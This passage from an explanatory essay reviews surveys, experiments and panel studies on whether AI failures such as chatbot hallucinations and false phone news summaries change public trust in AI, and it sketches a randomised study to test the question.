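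Surveys of people who have encountered hallucinations find the same mixture. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their trust hadn't changed, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant one. Some in the last group hadn't known that chatbots make things up until the survey showed them an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The causal claim predicts this kind of spread, at least across a person's own use of AI, and here it followed a single example that the participant had only read about. But the survey itself caused some of the loss of trust it recorded, and it didn't test whether that loss lasted.

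*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted people's comments on chatbots' mistakes and apologies. After a hallucination, about 18% of comments expressed distrust, 20% said that trust would depend on how the AI did in future, and another 20% accepted that AI makes mistakes. About 14% expressed a belief that it could improve. This belief may affect how long the damage lasts, since Longoni and colleagues cite a study in which an algorithm that could learn from its mistakes didn't lose more trust than a person did. Companies appeal to the same belief when they say a feature is "in beta", though it presumably weakens if the feature stays in beta for years.

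### Experiments that measured opinions of AI

Most of the research above measured trust in a particular system. In two experiments, researchers randomly varied people's experience of AI, then asked for their views on AI more broadly.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 they asked a random half to use ChatGPT for three short tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work, and the other half to do them without it. The survey took about 28 minutes, and the questions about AI came straight after the tasks.

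Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI benefited people like them or did more good than harm in products. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Half an hour with one product can therefore change a person's view of AI in general, at least for a few minutes.

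The vast majority of people who used ChatGPT for the half-hour rated it useful. Nobody in the experiment got a faulty version, so it doesn't show whether a bad half-hour would have the opposite effect. The participants were also fairly new to the technology, since only 30% used ChatGPT every week, and first impressions of a new tool may be unusually strong.

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes the other experiment, in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 American online workers. They told the workers that either an algorithm or a member of staff had decided who would get the better-paid of two tasks. The choice was actually random, and everyone did the same work. Workers who were told an algorithm had decided were less satisfied and put in less effort. But in a survey four to seven days later, which appeared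 to come from a different employer, their views on using AI in public policy were no different from other workers'. This was true even of those told that the algorithm had turned them down.

This is probably the best direct evidence against the causal claim, because it measured attitudes before and after, used random assignment and hid the purpose of the final survey. But the algorithm disappointed people by rejecting them, which, unlike a broken phone feature, isn't obviously an error. The final questions were also about government decisions such as parole and food stamps, and a worker might conclude that AI is unreliable without seeing any connection to parole.

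Reading about AI did change the workers' minds. As part of the task, some of them sorted eight expert comments about AI's effects on society. One group received mostly favourable comments and another mostly unfavourable ones. Days later, those who had read mostly favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than workers who had read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who had read mostly unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. The effects were weaker or absent in other areas, such as parole.

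These results suggest that news about AI's failures could affect people's opinion of AI more than their own encounters with them. Relatively few iPhone owners can have received the false alert about Luigi Mangione, but millions could read about the BBC's complaint. Longoni's participants also read about a failure rather than experiencing one. If the damage comes mainly from news coverage, improving accuracy would do little to repair it unless the improvement was also reported.

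### Why users like AI more than non-users do

People who use AI tend to view it more favourably, as in NORC's data. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) also found that past use of a language model was one of the main factors associated with how concerned Americans were about AI. These associations don't establish that experience improves people's opinion of AI, or that bad features do little harm.

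Comparing users with non-users can't show how using AI changes people's opinion of it, because people choose whether to use it. In a hypothetical group of 50 optimists and 50 pessimists, 40 of the optimists and 10 of the pessimists try a chatbot. The chatbot is terrible, so 10 of those optimists become pessimists, and no pessimists become optimists. Of the 50 people who tried it, 30 are still optimists, or 60%, compared with 10 of the 50 who didn't, or 20%. Users are three times as likely as non-users to be optimists, even though using the chatbot only made people more pessimistic.

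The gap widens if the ten disappointed people stop being users. Then 30 of the remaining 40 users are optimists (75%), compared with 10 of the 60 non-users (17%).

Surveys of current users also underrepresent people who have stopped using AI. In January 2025, Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, surveyed 500 Americans who used language models. Of these, 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on one, so a serious failure doesn't drive everyone away. But the survey can't show how many people quit AI for good after such a mistake, because they were less likely to be included.

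### Following the same people

Researchers in a panel study survey the same people more than once, so they can tell whether individuals changed their minds or different people became users. Several recent panel studies have tracked opinions of AI.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 people three times over more than a year. Their positive attitudes towards AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, but their negative attitudes also fell, from 3.45 to 3.17, and they reported becoming more dependent on AI. This looks more like people getting used to a tool than turning against it. However, the study wasn't about product failures, and its sample is too small to compare people who had a bad experience with those who didn't.

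*Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger panel. It surveyed 12,224 US residents in two rounds a year apart, mainly to learn which social groups take up language models fastest. A sample that large could let researchers compare people who had recently encountered a bad AI feature with similar people who had not, provided the survey asked about it.

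Germany's Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien has surveyed the same Americans six times. The questionnaire for the latest round, *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, counts Siri and Apple Intelligence as AI alongside ChatGPT and Claude. This helps show how opinions develop across everyday products, but answers to a general question about "AI" then mix views of the weakest assistants with views of the strongest models.

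The longest record of attitudes comes from *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), which surveyed and interviewed Chinese painters every year from 2021 to 2025. The painters moved from resistance to pragmatic acceptance, and then to reconsidering what AI meant for their work. If the research had stopped halfway, it would have shown only the move toward acceptance.

Even a large panel survey can't fully show whether bad experiences with AI change people's opinion of it. Suppose people who report a bad experience in March are more negative about AI in September. The experience may have soured them, or they may already have been losing patience with AI and noticed mistakes that others overlooked. A layoff at work could also have forced them to use AI more and made them resent it. Surveying the same people twice makes it possible to account for differences between them that stay constant,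 but not for those that develop between surveys.

### What a falling poll can and can't show

National polls are unlikely to show whether a failed launch changed opinion of AI, even if commentators connect the launch to a drop in the months after it. Suppose 15% of adults notice a false summary on their phones, and one in ten of them becomes more concerned than excited about AI. The national share who feel that way rises by 1.5 points, which is less than the 1.8-point margin of error in Pew's latest poll, and the margin on a change between two polls is even larger. A flat poll therefore doesn't show that the failure was harmless.

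If the figure moves much more than that, something else is probably responsible. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* asked people to describe in their own words how AI would change things over the next five years, and job loss was by far the most common theme. Respondents were also 14 points more pessimistic about the future than about changes that had already happened. This counts somewhat against the idea that bad products drive public opinion, because people's experience of products is in the past. Electricity bills, AI in schools and a general distrust of technology companies could also lower the figure. So could AI's successes, since people may find AI that proves famous theorems more alarming than AI that garbles headlines.

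Young adults' opinion of AI fell the most in Gallup's 2026 poll. They use chatbots heavily and therefore see many mistakes, but many are also looking for their first jobs, so either disappointment with the products or worry about work could explain the change.

Comparing owners of different iPhones would isolate the effect of a disappointing product better than national polls do. Apple Intelligence runs on the iPhone 15 Pro but not on the ordinary iPhone 15. Researchers could compare what owners of each phone said about AI before December 2024, when the summaries spread, and afterwards. If concern rose from 45% to 51% among Pro owners and from 48% to 52% among the others, the extra two points would be an estimate of the feature's effect. News about jobs and about the false alerts reached both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out, and the estimate would cover only what owners experienced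 themselves. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, which would need a survey that happened to record people's phone models at the right time.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing who gets a bad feature, and they don't need a technology company's permission to do it. In an experiment described in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, researchers used a browser extension to reorder what people saw on X, formerly Twitter. The experiment had 1,256 participants, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Within days, small changes in how much hostile political content people saw had affected their feelings about the opposing party.

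A similar extension, or a phone app, could summarise people's news for a month. One group would get summaries that editors had checked, another would get summaries with the model's ordinary mistakes, and a third would get plain headlines. In both summary groups, half the participants would first see a modest description of the feature and half a glossy advertisement. This would separate the effects of overselling and poor quality, which work differently in Oliver's model. The researchers would have to filter out dangerous errors and correct the rest at the end of the month, so that participants also learned about mistakes they had missed.

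Participants would answer questions about AI before the month began, a week after it ended and again six months later. The questions should start with the feature, then cover its maker, a rival's assistant, and finally AI's abilities and its effect on society. If only the ratings of the feature and its maker fell, that would mean participants had limited their blame to the brand. If ratings of the rival's assistant fell too, Longoni's effect would have appeared in an ordinary product. A drop after a week that disappeared by six months would suggest that bad launches hurt AI's reputation only briefly. As in Margalit and Raviv's experiment, the later surveys should appear to come from someone else, so that participants don't guess what the researchers hope to find.

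The study would have to be large. By a common rule, each group needs about 16/d² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. If the effect were as large as the 0.36 in the Arkansas experiment, about 125 people per group would be enough. But the 0.36 comes from people who had all just read about a serious failure. If only one participant in five noticed a mistake during the month, the average effect would shrink to about 0.07, and each group would need around 3,100 people. Measuring attitudes beforehand would reduce that number, because researchers could then adjust for each person's initial attitude.

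Some people would get annoyed and switch the summaries off. The researchers should keep surveying them and count them in their original group, because they are the most likely to have changed their minds about AI.
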